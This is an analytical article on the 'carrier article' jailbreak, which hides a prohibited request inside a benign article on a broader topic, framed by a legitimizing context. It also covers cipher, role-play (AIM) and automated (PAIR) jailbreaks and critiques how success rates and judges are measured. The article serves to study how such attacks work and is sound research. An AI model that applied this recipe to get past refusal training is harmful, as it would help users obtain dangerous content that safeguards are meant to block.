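# The Carrier Article Jailbreak: Hiding Prohibited Requests Inside Benign Text

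## Refusal training and the ways of disguising a request before August 2024

The carrier article jailbreak is a method for getting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker has a second language model write a harmless article on a related, broader topic, then puts the unaltered request inside it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* in August 2024 and revised it in February 2025. By August 2024, researchers and hobbyists had spent well over a year collecting ways to disguise such requests, most of which altered the request itself or gave the model a role to play.

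### Refusal training and why it fails

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a large body of text. Its developers then fine-tune it on judgments by people or other models about which replies are better. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It makes a refusal the likely reply to certain inputs but does not delete what the model learned earlier. The first few words of a reply matter a lot, because the model tends to continue as it began, whether by apologizing and refusing or by helping. The training does have an effect. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than its predecessor GPT-3.5.

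A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made this testable in *Jailbroken* by submitting altered versions of requests that the model refuses. They counted a reply as a success only if it was on topic for the original request, and counted a refusal as a failure. They labelled replies that missed the point "unclear", such as a recipe for bath bombs in reply to a question about bombs. That label matters for any attack that surrounds a request with other text, because the model may respond only to the other text.

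Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The first arises because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which the first two goals conflict with the third. The second arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so the model understands some inputs well but never learned to refuse them. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Those models are long out of date, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same two explanations to organize its list of manual jailbreak techniques.

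### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access they need. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send text to the target model (the model under attack) and read its replies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, points out that the attacker can still learn from refusals and try again, or rehearse on a substitute model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute with them. The best-known white-box attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output would shift with each small change of input, to find a string of characters to append to the request. A white-box attacker can also edit the weights or alter the model's internal activations while it runs, according to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026).

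Surveys draw the line between white-box and black-box attacks differently. *SoK* (2025), a separate survey of prompt security, has a gray-box category for attackers who see some extra signal, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens. Wang and colleagues count such attacks as white-box. The carrier article is a black-box attack even by their stricter definition, since it uses only the target model's text output.

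### Attention

The argument for the carrier article is based on attention, the mechanism a transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) uses to weight earlier tokens when computing its next step. The model gives each earlier token a relevance score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so if one rises, others must fall.

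Suppose three earlier tokens score 2, 0 and 0. The first gets a weight of about 0.79. If we add three more tokens that also score 0, its weight drops to about 0.60, although its own score has not changed. If the three new tokens score 1 instead, its weight drops to about 0.42. Added text therefore reduces the weight of the other tokens more when it scores as relevant than when it scores as irrelevant.

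Wang and colleagues reason from this that a harmless article close to the topic of a prohibited query (the request that the target model refuses when asked directly) should draw weight away from whatever triggers the refusal. The arithmetic is sound, but a real model computes many such sets of weights in every layer, and softmax alone does not establish that refusal depends on any particular one. The article also draws weight away from the words the model needs to answer the query. Wang and colleagues accept this second problem and treat distraction by the article as a drawback to limit.

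### Two ways of counting success

Published jailbreak success rates are of two kinds, which can differ greatly. The prompt success rate is the share of individual attack prompts that succeed. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals reached at least once within the allowed number of attempts. Suppose an attacker tries twenty prompts for each of ten goals, and 30 of the 200 prompts succeed. The prompt success rate is 15%, but the attack success rate is 80% if the successes are spread over eight goals and 20% if they all fall on two.

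Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate how repeated tries change the second figure. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 1% chance per try and 392 tries, the probability is 98%. They chose 392 because an earlier paper had used it. That paper reported 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, but it used the best of 392 replies per goal for its own method and only one reply per goal for GCG.

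They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model with a reputation for refusing, and sampled 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges (the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success), so the figures are not exactly comparable. Some of the 160 requests were also barely harmful. Even so, an attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts and the success rate from simply repeating the plain request.

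Judges also introduce errors into measured attack success rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge overcounts successful attacks on one model and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

The August 2024 version of the carrier article paper reports prompt success rates, while the February 2025 version reports attack success rates for its main test, so a difference between their headline numbers isn't evidence of a trend.

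### The disguises, by what they change

An attacker can disguise the wording of a request by translating it into a language that refusal training barely covered, or by encoding it in Base64, Morse code or a simple letter-substitution cipher. Replacing a sensitive word with a rarer synonym works on the same principle. These disguises are the clearest cases of mismatched generalization, and they work only if the model can still understand the request.

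Some attacks leave the request legible but change the frame around it. AIM, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", is a widely shared role-play prompt that assigns the model an amoral persona. According to Tian and Tandon's *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), DeepInception places the request inside layers of fiction, and ReNeLLM rewrites it and then nests it in a scenario. Attackers can also claim a respectable purpose. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies "for research" and "for educational purposes" under competing objectives, since such phrases strengthen the pull toward helpfulness.

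Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) automates the search for a disguise. One language model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and the first model revises the prompt based on the reply. The loop needs only black-box access to the target and runs without human involvement. The resulting prompts usually place the request in a frame, often a fictional one, so PAIR often produces the same kind of prompt as role-play jailbreaks but finds it through automated search.

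Some methods disguise a request by changing the text around it. Prompt Packer embeds the request in a composite instruction whose other parts are harmless. *SequentialBreak* (2024) places a harmful prompt among several innocent ones in a single message. It attributes the result to the model focusing on some prompts and neglecting others, much as the carrier article paper does. Although *SequentialBreak* often appears in lists with the earlier methods, it dates from November 2024, three months after the carrier article. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had already listed "distractor" instructions, meaning many random requests written one after another, among the inputs that refusal training fails to cover.

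Surrounding a harmful request with harmless tasks can make a model carry it out less fully. Tian and Tandon found this in several of the models they tested as they added more harmless tasks.

### Logic-chain injection, April 2024

Four months before the carrier article, three of its seven authors published a different way of using a harmless text, which they called logic-chain injection (Wang, Liu and Cao, 2024, *Hidden You Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives*). The attacker breaks the request into statements that are each innocent alone but together carry the same meaning. The attacker scatters them through a harmless article on a similar topic, in places where a reader would tend to connect them. The target model has to reassemble the request before it can answer.

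The authors cite two inspirations: the observation from social psychology that people miss a lie more easily when it sits among truths, and return-oriented programming, a software attack that strings together harmless fragments already present in a program instead of bringing in malicious code. They say they wanted to fool human security reviewers as well as the model, and they criticized existing jailbreaks for being obvious to anyone who read them.

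The paper's evidence is limited to individual examples with ChatGPT, with no success rates. It reports no trial with human reviewers, so its most distinctive claim is untested. Some of the examples hide only a harmless instruction, so they show that a model can pick up a scattered message but not that refusal training fails on a harmful one.

This paper already discusses attention, but logic-chain injection works only if the model attends from one fragment to the next and so puts the request together. The carrier article, according to the paper that introduced it, instead needs attention to spread away from a request that is already complete.

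### What the carrier article hides

The carrier article therefore belongs with the methods that change the text around a request and leave the request itself whole and readable. A human reviewer who reads the entire prompt will see the prohibited query in plain words, so the method gives up the April 2024 aim of hiding the query from such a reader. However, it avoids a weakness of translation and fragmentation, which can lose the request's meaning before the model answers.

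Wang and colleagues contrast their own prompts with PAIR and AIM, which they call "logic traps", meaning arguments or stories that a person can follow. They present their prompts as needing no such coherence. This is a fair description of the 2024 version, but the 2025 version adds a query context, an opening that gives a setting in which the query would seem legitimate. This is a frame in the ordinary sense. In the taxonomy from *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), the harmless article fits best under "Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment", which covers distractor instructions and requests buried in long prompts. The query context fits under "Benign Context Framing", in the same family as role-play. Neither belongs under "Encoding & Obfuscation", the category that includes ciphers.

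*When Safety Detectors Aren't Enough* (Geng, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes toxic stealth, which is hiding the harmful content, from linguistic stealth, which is keeping the prompt natural as language. In tests on 50 harmful requests, existing attacks tended to achieve one and fail at the other. A cipher attack hid the content best, as scored by Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harm, but a grammar checker counted about 161 errors, compared with 0.04 for the plain requests. AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompt templates, produced prompts that read more naturally than the plain requests, but Llama Guard's score still revealed the harmful content. GCG achieved neither kind of stealth. Its prompts had a perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model, of about 2,900, compared with 39 for the plain requests.

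Geng and colleagues did not include the carrier article among the eight attacks they tested, so its stealth has to be inferred from how it works. It has a good deal of linguistic stealth because every sentence is ordinary prose, though the query may not fit the sentences around it. It has almost no toxic stealth because, much like the fluent attacks Geng and colleagues describe, it wraps the original request in better text but leaves its meaning exposed. The model's reply is also in plain language. When Geng and colleagues applied safety detectors, the success rate of most of the attacks they tested fell below 20%.

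## August 2024: the method and its first test on four requests

The prohibited query stays whole and readable, so only the surrounding text can get it past refusal training. Wang and colleagues therefore put most of their effort into choosing the subject of that text. They wanted a program to find a subject that is close to the query's but that a model will discuss freely.

### From the query to the carrier article

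The program takes the query's main words and looks up their hypernyms, or words for broader categories, in WordNet, a dictionary database that Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and links each set to a more general one. The links from "dog" lead up through "canine", "carnivore", "mammal" and "vertebrate" to "animal", and end at "entity", the broadest category for nouns. An article about mammals is still partly about dogs, but the connection weakens further up the chain, and an article about entities could be about anything. A word with several senses has several chains. For example, "bank" leads to institutions in one sense and to land in another.

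A second language model, called the composer model, then writes a harmless article from the hypernyms. For a question about washing a dog, the article might be about caring for animals. The program places the query between two sentences of the article, sends the result to the target model, then moves the query to the next gap and tries again. PAIR, by contrast, rewrites its prompt in response to each reply.

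A ten-sentence article has nine gaps between sentences, so it yields nine prompts. Because all nine use the same article and query, nine successes are weaker evidence than nine successes on different requests would be.

### The softmax argument

Wang and colleagues base their explanation on the definition of attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. The model takes a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers), one from each token, using softmax weights that sum to one. A related article that takes up more of the weight should therefore leave less for whatever triggers a refusal.

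Suppose the query has ten tokens that each score 2, the article has 150 tokens, and we ignore everything else in the prompt. Since *e*² is about 7.39, the query contributes 73.9 to the softmax sum. If the article's tokens score 0, they contribute 1 each, or 150 in all, and the query's share of the weight is 73.9 / 223.9, or about 33%. If the article is on a related topic and its tokens score 1.5, they contribute about 4.48 each, or 672 in all, and the query's share drops to about 10%.

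About 670 tokens of unrelated text at score 0 would also bring the query down to 10%. If the argument is right, a long enough unrelated article should therefore work as well as a short related one, at least in getting past refusal. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, because they varied topic and length in separate experiments.

A bigger difficulty is that the model has to understand the query to answer it, and softmax doesn't explain why dilution would weaken refusal but not comprehension. Within a single set of weights, two tokens with scores *a* and *b* always receive weights in the ratio *e*^(*a* − *b*), so added text reduces both by the same proportion as long as their scores stay the same. In the example, the weight of every query token falls from about 3.3% to about 1%, whether the token might trigger a refusal or is needed for the answer.

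The argument needs a further assumption. One possibility is that refusal requires more attention than comprehension does. For example, a model might refuse when the query holds at least 20% of the weight and understand the query when it holds at least 5%. This model would refuse at 33% and answer at 10%. If the related article grew to about 530 tokens, the query's share would fall to 3% and the model would respond to something else. This matches a pattern in the experiments on article length, but the thresholds are invented.

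Alternatively, the article might offset some of the loss in comprehension. Text about animals could help a model interpret a question about dogs without adding a reason to refuse. This is closer to the view of Wang and colleagues, who expect the article to activate neurons related to the query's meaning and suppress those that lead to refusal.

Later research makes it plausible that a model can understand a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 pairs of models before and after the training that follows pretraining. Attention already carried strong signals of harmfulness before that training. Afterwards, it was mainly the MLPs, the components in each layer that process one token's vector at a time, that turned such signals into refusal. A model can therefore still recognize harm while its refusal comes late. *HARC* (2026) describes a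 different failure, in which the model doesn't recognize a jailbreak prompt as harmful but does recognize the harmful content while writing it. Either failure would let a model understand a query and answer it. Neither finding shows that a harmless article causes such a failure by drawing attention away.

Dilution may also be weaker in real models than in the example. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that every token's weight must eventually shrink toward zero as a prompt grows, provided the scores stay within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no token among *n* can hold more than *e*^δ / *n* of the weight. This supports the general argument for dilution. But when they ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Gemma 2B, a small Google model, δ averaged 5.69 across the attention heads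 (the components that each compute one set of weights). For a prompt of 160 tokens, the formula then gives a limit of about 1.85, which has no effect because a weight can't exceed 1. Ten query tokens that scored 5.69 above 150 article tokens would keep about 95% of the weight. How much an article of this size dilutes the query therefore depends on the actual scores.

A large drop in weight doesn't necessarily change what the model does next. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can discard the contribution of irrelevant tokens if their vectors point in a separate direction, and a later rescaling step can then restore the strength of what remains. This suggests a better version of the argument for the carrier article method, in which a related article matters because it adds competing content that the model can't easily filter out, and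 the lower percentage is a side effect.

Wang and colleagues did not measure attention in either version of the carrier article paper, though they could have done so for the Llama and Vicuna models, whose weights are public. Other researchers took up the question only in 2025 and 2026.

### Four requests and seven models

Wang and colleagues first tested the method with four requests, on making dynamite, insulting someone, cheating in games and laundering money. They tried it on seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the open-source Vicuna-13B. They used no system prompt, the standing instructions a developer usually places before the user's message, so the results describe the models alone, not finished products.

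People judged the replies, which was sensible for a small test given how automated judges performed at the time. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, three expert annotators agreed on 95% of 100 sample replies, while one of the automated judges missed 74% of the successful jailbreaks.

No prompt succeeded against Claude 3. The average prompt success rate for the other models was 21.28% for Gemini 1.5, 27.66% and 30.85% for the two Llama models, 56.38% for GPT-4 Turbo, and 92.55% for GPT-3.5. Each percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 94 (20 for Gemini 1.5, 87 for GPT-3.5), so each model probably received 94 prompts, or about 23 per request.

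Success rates differed greatly between requests. GPT-4 Turbo's overall rate was 56.38%, but its rate on the request about insults was 4.55%, or one success in 22 prompts, so the other three requests must have averaged about 72%. With only four requests, replacing one could change a model's average substantially, even with 94 prompts per model. The test shows that the method can work on several models but gives little idea of how often it would work on other requests.

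The paper also describes its models carelessly. The text lists six target models, leaving out Vicuna, while the tables have seven. It calls Claude 3 open-source, then proprietary a few lines later. It also says the method works on "all other 5 LLMs", although the tables show successes on six. These errors don't change any results, but they are a reason to check the tables.

### Claude 3 and the comparison with PAIR

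Wang and colleagues said they could not investigate why the attack failed on Claude 3, because the model is proprietary. If Claude 3 also received 94 prompts and each was an independent trial, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The trials weren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger. The result doesn't show that Claude 3 resisted jailbreaks in general, since *Graph of Attacks* (2025) reports 68% success on it with a different method.

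The comparison with PAIR is harder to accept. Wang and colleagues ran the published PAIR tool on the same four requests, and it scored 0% on every request for every model. PAIR's own paper, which counts the share of 100 goals reached within at most 90 queries each, reports these rates:

| Target model in PAIR's own test | Share of goals reached |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% |
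| GPT-3.5 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% |
| Claude (two older versions) | 3% and 0% |

The zeros for Llama-2 and Claude 3 are unsurprising, but chance is unlikely to explain the zero for Vicuna. If each request had an 88% chance of success, PAIR would fail on all four about once in 5,000 tests. The different ways of counting can't explain the gap either, because a method that succeeds on even one request has at least one successful prompt and so scores above zero on both measures. PAIR's developers also kept the models' default system prompts where these existed, which would, if anything, have made their task harder.

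PAIR worked better in another study, *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which reports that it succeeded on 72.8% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 84.1% with Gemini-Pro. Those questions were easier, since asking them plainly already worked 34.4% and 55.9% of the time, but PAIR still raised both rates considerably.

A fault in the setup seems the more likely explanation for PAIR's 28 zeros out of 28, though some of the four requests may have been unusually hard for it and some of the models were newer. Wang and colleagues' table therefore can't support the claim that the carrier article beats PAIR.

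### Related and unrelated articles

To test whether the topic matters, Wang and colleagues kept the procedure the same but had the composer model write about subjects unrelated to the query. Success fell sharply on average. The paper's most striking figure is GPT-3.5's drop from 92.55% to 2.04%, but the four entries for GPT-3.5 in the same table are 44%, 0%, 0% and 4.35%, which average about 12%. Two other models have averages that don't match their entries:

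| Target model | Average printed in the paper | Average of the four entries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.14% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.14% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 5.10% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.04% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.59% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 6.12% | 6.3% |

The requests had slightly different numbers of prompts, which could explain small differences but not the gaps for Llama-3 and GPT-3.5. Llama-3's printed average is identical to Llama-2's, which suggests a copying error. For GPT-3.5, the average may be right and the 44% entry a misprint for 4%, in which case the entries average 2.1%. Either way, GPT-3.5 did far worse with unrelated articles, so the main finding holds for that model.

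GPT-4 Turbo's results fit the theory less well. On the request about insults, it answered 44% of the prompts that used an unrelated article and only 4.55% of those that used a related one. It also answered about 46% of the money-laundering prompts that used an unrelated article. So the attack can work without a related article, and on at least one request a related article coincided with a much lower success rate.

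Where a related article does help, attention is only one possible reason. A request that fits the surrounding text may look like part of a legitimate discussion, while one in an unrelated article stands out. A breakdown of how the prompts with unrelated articles failed would help, but the paper does not give one. If dilution was too weak, most failures should be refusals. If the models answered something else in the article, the explanation must be different.

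### Where the query sits and how long the article is

Wang and colleagues also compared success rates with the query placed in the front, middle or rear third of each article. The averages across six models were nearly equal, at 47.85%, 44.45% and 47.13%.

This bears on the attention argument because, as Veličković and colleagues explain, GPT-style models let each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. When the query is near the front, most of the article comes after it and can't dilute what the model computes there. If refusal were decided at that point, the attack should work worst with the query at the front. The first word of the reply, however, can draw on the whole prompt. Nearly equal rates across positions would therefore suggest that any dilution that matters happens late, when the model begins its answer.

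The position table is too unreliable to support much. Both Llama models have the same three rates, 15.63%, 16.67% and 15.63%. A model's overall rate must lie between its lowest and highest rates by position, but the paper reports overall rates of 27.66% and 30.85% for these models. The paper still concludes that the Llama models are most vulnerable in the middle, based on a difference of about one percentage point.

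GPT-3.5's figures are possible but strange, because its rates of 100%, 88.89% and 63.08% average 84%, well below the overall 92.55%. If equal numbers of prompts had the query in the front and middle thirds, only about 6% of all prompts could have had it in the rear third.

The experiment on length fits the softmax argument better. Wang and colleagues tried articles of 2 to 14 sentences on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and success was low at both extremes. With short articles, most failures were refusals. With long ones, the models mostly replied to other topics in the article and left the query unanswered, which Wei and colleagues would have labelled "unclear". So as dilution increased, refusals became less common first, and answers to the query became less common later, as in the model with two invented thresholds.

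An explanation that doesn't involve attention would predict the same order. In a short text, the query is obviously the point, so the model treats it as a request and refuses, whereas in a long text, the article itself looks like the point and gives the model more subjects to respond to. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring what happens inside the model.

### Sampling temperature

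The last experiment varied how randomly the model picks its next word. A higher sampling temperature makes it choose less likely words more often. The target was Llama-2-13B, which was not among the seven models in the main test. As the temperature rose across four settings, successes fell from 44 of 50 runs to 17 of 50. Letting the model choose from a wider range of words also reduced success. These results contradict the 2024 version's conclusion that success increases "when the model is less deterministic".

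The results look repeatable, since the default configuration succeeded in 34, 32 and 32 of 50 runs in three separate series. But at a low temperature a model gives nearly the same reply each time, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for a related setting. If the 50 runs used the same prompt, they amount to little more than one observation. A prompt whose most likely reply is a refusal would show the reverse trend, with almost no successes at low temperature and a few more as randomness increases.

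Some outputs were also hard to classify. In one configuration, several replies about dynamite shifted to firecrackers. In other configurations, replies differed mainly in whether they included the essential components. A stricter or looser judge could have reported quite different counts from the same replies.

The February 2025 revision drops the mistaken conclusion about randomness but keeps the 2.04% figure for GPT-3.5 and the impossible position rates for the Llama models.

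## February 2025: the revised method and the test on 100 goals

For the new main experiment in the February 2025 revision, Wang and colleagues added a second component to the harmless text and tested the result on 100 goals from a public benchmark, with up to 50 attempts per goal. They now used a language model instead of people to judge the replies. They dropped "Neural" from the title but still explain the method in terms of neurons that the article supposedly activates or suppresses.

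The revised paper keeps much of the 2024 material. The tables for the four original requests reappear without the column for Claude 3, the only model on which every prompt had failed. In the table on query position, one column is labeled GPT-4 instead of GPT-4 Turbo, but its figures are unchanged.

### The query context

The new component is the query context, a legitimate-seeming setting for the query. For a question about washing a dog, the context might be that someone is preparing a class for new pet owners and wants help. The program generates both the context and the hypernym article from the query, and together they now make up the carrier article.

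In 2024, models given long articles often replied to something in the text other than the query. Wang and colleagues expect the context to correct this by keeping the reply on the query's subject. But putting a request in a respectable setting is also a well-known jailbreak, because it gives the model a reason to help. The 2025 prompt therefore combines two methods, and we can't tell from its overall success rate which of them was responsible.

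### JailbreakBench

The 100 goals come from the benchmark in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). It has ten goals in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, such as malware, fraud, disinformation and physical harm. The developers wrote 55 of the goals and took the other 45 from earlier collections, avoiding the duplicates and impossible requests they had found in some of them. Each goal has a harmless counterpart on the same topic for testing whether a model or a defense refuses too much.

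For a new attack, a researcher submits one prompt per goal. The benchmark's software sends each prompt to the target model with random sampling turned off, and a judge model classifies the single reply as a success or failure. To choose the judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 replies to jailbreak prompts and added 100 harmless examples. Meta's Llama-3-70B matched the labels 90.7% of the time. It wrongly classified 11.6% of the failures as successes and 5.5% of the successes as failures. A simple search for refusal phrases matched the labels only 56% of the time.

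Wang and colleagues call their judge "Llama3 7B", a size that Meta never released. They may have meant the benchmark's 70B model or the smaller Llama-3-8B. The difference matters because Chao and colleagues rejected the 8B model, which often refused to act as a judge even with instructions written for the purpose.

A model judge was hard to avoid here. At 50 attempts for each of 100 goals, one target model can produce 5,000 replies.

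### Results and the comparison with other attacks

Wang and colleagues tested the four models the benchmark supports. Within 50 attempts per goal, the carrier article worked for 76 of the 100 goals on Vicuna-13B, 49 on Llama-2-7B, 77 on GPT-3.5 (78 in the paper's text) and 50 on GPT-4. The average success rate is 63% with either GPT-3.5 figure.

In 2024 they had run PAIR themselves and recorded zero successes. This time they used published figures, which average 44% for PAIR and 23% for the role-play prompt AIM. These match the rates that Chao and colleagues report for the same four models, alongside two other attacks:

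| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier article (2025) | 76% | 49% | 77% | 50% | 63% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% | 43.5% |
| AIM | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.5% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% | 33.5% |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% | 87.5% |

The last attack in the table beats the carrier article on every model, by about 25 points on average. It combines a hand-tuned prompt template with a string of characters that a program improves by trial and error, guided by the probabilities that the target model assigns to its output tokens. Wang and colleagues' definition makes this a white-box attack, so they were consistent in leaving it out of a comparison of black-box attacks. But their claim to outperform existing methods holds only for black-box attacks, and even among those, AIM did better on Vicuna.

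PAIR had a larger search budget than the carrier article. It ran 30 parallel conversations of up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries to the target per goal. Its average ranged from 30 queries on GPT-3.5 to 88 on Llama-2. AIM is a fixed template with no search. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against AIM because it was so widely known.

The methods differ more in how many replies reached the final judge. PAIR uses its own judge during the search and then submits a single prompt. The benchmark forbids attacks from using its judge during the search, so that they can't adapt to its mistakes. Wang and colleagues counted a goal as reached if any of up to 50 attempts succeeded, so the carrier article had up to 50 chances per goal to benefit from a misjudged reply, while PAIR and AIM had one.

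Nearly two-thirds of the carrier article's average lead over PAIR comes from Llama-2, where the carrier article reached 49 goals and PAIR reached none. Chao and colleagues ran Llama-2 with a system prompt instructing it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. With that prompt, the model also refused more than 60% of the benchmark's harmless requests. The comparison is fair only if the carrier article was tested with the same prompt, but Wang and colleagues had used no system prompts in 2024. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the carrier article leads by 7 and 6 goals out of 100, which could be due to chance.

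### What 50 attempts do to a score

If every attempt on every goal had the same independent chance of success, 1.4% per attempt would be enough to succeed on about half the goals in 50 attempts, since 1 − 0.986^50 is about 0.51. That would account for the results on GPT-4 and Llama-2. GPT-3.5's 77 goals would require about 2.9% per attempt.

Real attempts aren't independent, because they share a query and much of the surrounding text, and some goals are easier than others. At the opposite extreme, every attempt could succeed on half the goals and fail on the rest. Half of all prompts would then work, but the score would still be 50%, because it only counts the goals reached within 50 attempts. The score therefore can't distinguish the two cases, though they differ for an attacker. With a 1.4% chance per attempt, an attacker needs about 70 attempts on average and produces many failures that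 a provider could notice, while in the other case one message is enough for half the goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they sent 100 plain harmful requests to Llama-2 models and sampled 49 replies to each. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at almost every randomness setting, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the replies became more random. Extra randomness made success less likely for many requests, while giving a small chance to others that had practically none before, and many of these succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

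Wang and colleagues report no baseline for plain requests repeated 50 times on the 100 goals, so it is hard to tell how much of the 49% on Llama-2 is due to the carrier article. The 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues reached on the same model with plain requests can't substitute for this baseline, because their requests were milder and their sampling was very random.

### How far judges overstate success

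Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. If the judge wrongly passes 1% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, then over 50 attempts it will count about 39% of the goals that the attack never reached as successes (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). Wrongly rejected successes don't balance this out, because a later attempt at the same goal may still succeed, while a goal stays counted after one false success.

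If the judge made independent errors at the 11.6% rate that Chao and colleagues measured for Llama-3-70B, it would credit nearly every goal within 50 attempts. But in one of the tests described below, it credited GPT-4 with only 5 goals out of 100. Even if all five were mistakes, that would imply an independent error rate of only about 1 in 1,000 replies. So the judge seems to have rejected refusals and off-topic replies reliably. The doubtful cases are replies that address the query but give little of what it asks for.

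Several studies from 2026 show that automated judges do badly on such replies. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judging methods with human labels. One test set held 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. When Mu used JailbreakBench's judging instructions with a Qwen model, only 64.7% of the replies it marked as successful were real successes. This and the other rates Mu reports imply that the model marked 85 replies as successful, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18 successes. The two kinds of error partly cancel for single replies, giving a measured success rate of 26% against a true 22%, but they would not over 50 attempts. Llama-3-70B is a different model, so it might do better or worse with the same instructions.

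In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The sample leaves out every reply that the first judge had marked as harmless, so the result is weak evidence of how well judges do on all the replies to an attack. The sample also includes replies to Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They advise collecting several apparent successes per goal instead of stopping at the first.

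The people in that study counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions wouldn't work. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard, which required a successful reply to be detailed and accurate. Five graduate students judged the results of five attacks on four models. The average success rate was about 11% by their judgments and about 39% by a widely used judging method based on GPT-4.

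Liu and colleagues report that PAIR's failures were mostly refusals, while ReNeLLM's rewritten and nested requests drew fewer refusals but many vague or superficial replies. They attribute such replies mainly to the irrelevant content that a disguise adds, which distracts the model from the request. A carrier article consists largely of added content, so it may well have the same problem.

None of these studies tested the carrier article, so they don't provide a corrected value for the 63%. PAIR's published rates may be inflated too. On Vicuna-7B, the students rated PAIR successful on 18.5% of requests, while the GPT-4 judge rated it successful on 43.5%. But the carrier article probably gains more from lenient judging, because the judge could score up to 50 of its replies per goal. People could have removed most of the doubt by checking one credited reply for each goal, a total of 252 replies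 across the four models.

### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with each component removed in turn, a procedure known as an ablation. The numbers of goals reached were:

| Target model | Both parts | Hypernym article only | Query context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 76 | 72 | 15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 49 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77 | 74 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
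| Average | 63 | 39.75 | 29 |

On Vicuna, nearly all of the attack's success comes from the hypernym article, as expected from the 2024 version. On GPT-3.5, either part is enough alone, and adding the article to the query context lowered the number of successes from 92 to 77. If the article helps by drawing the model's attention away from whatever triggers a refusal, it could add little on GPT-3.5, where the query context already worked for most goals, and the distraction may have prevented some successes.

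GPT-4 and Llama-2 show the opposite pattern. On GPT-4, the two parts used separately reached at most 10 different goals, while the combination reached 50. On Llama-2, the separate parts reached at most 12 and the combination reached 49. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so combining the parts has an effect on these models that neither part has alone.

When attempts with only the query context failed, the models had typically understood everything, answered the harmless part and refused the query. When attempts with only the article failed, most replies missed the point of the query, and fewer were refusals. Wang and colleagues conclude that the article helps to avoid refusal, that the context keeps the reply on topic, and that both are crucial. This fits the results for GPT-4 and Llama-2, but not for GPT-3.5, which did best without the article, or Vicuna, which barely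 needed the context.

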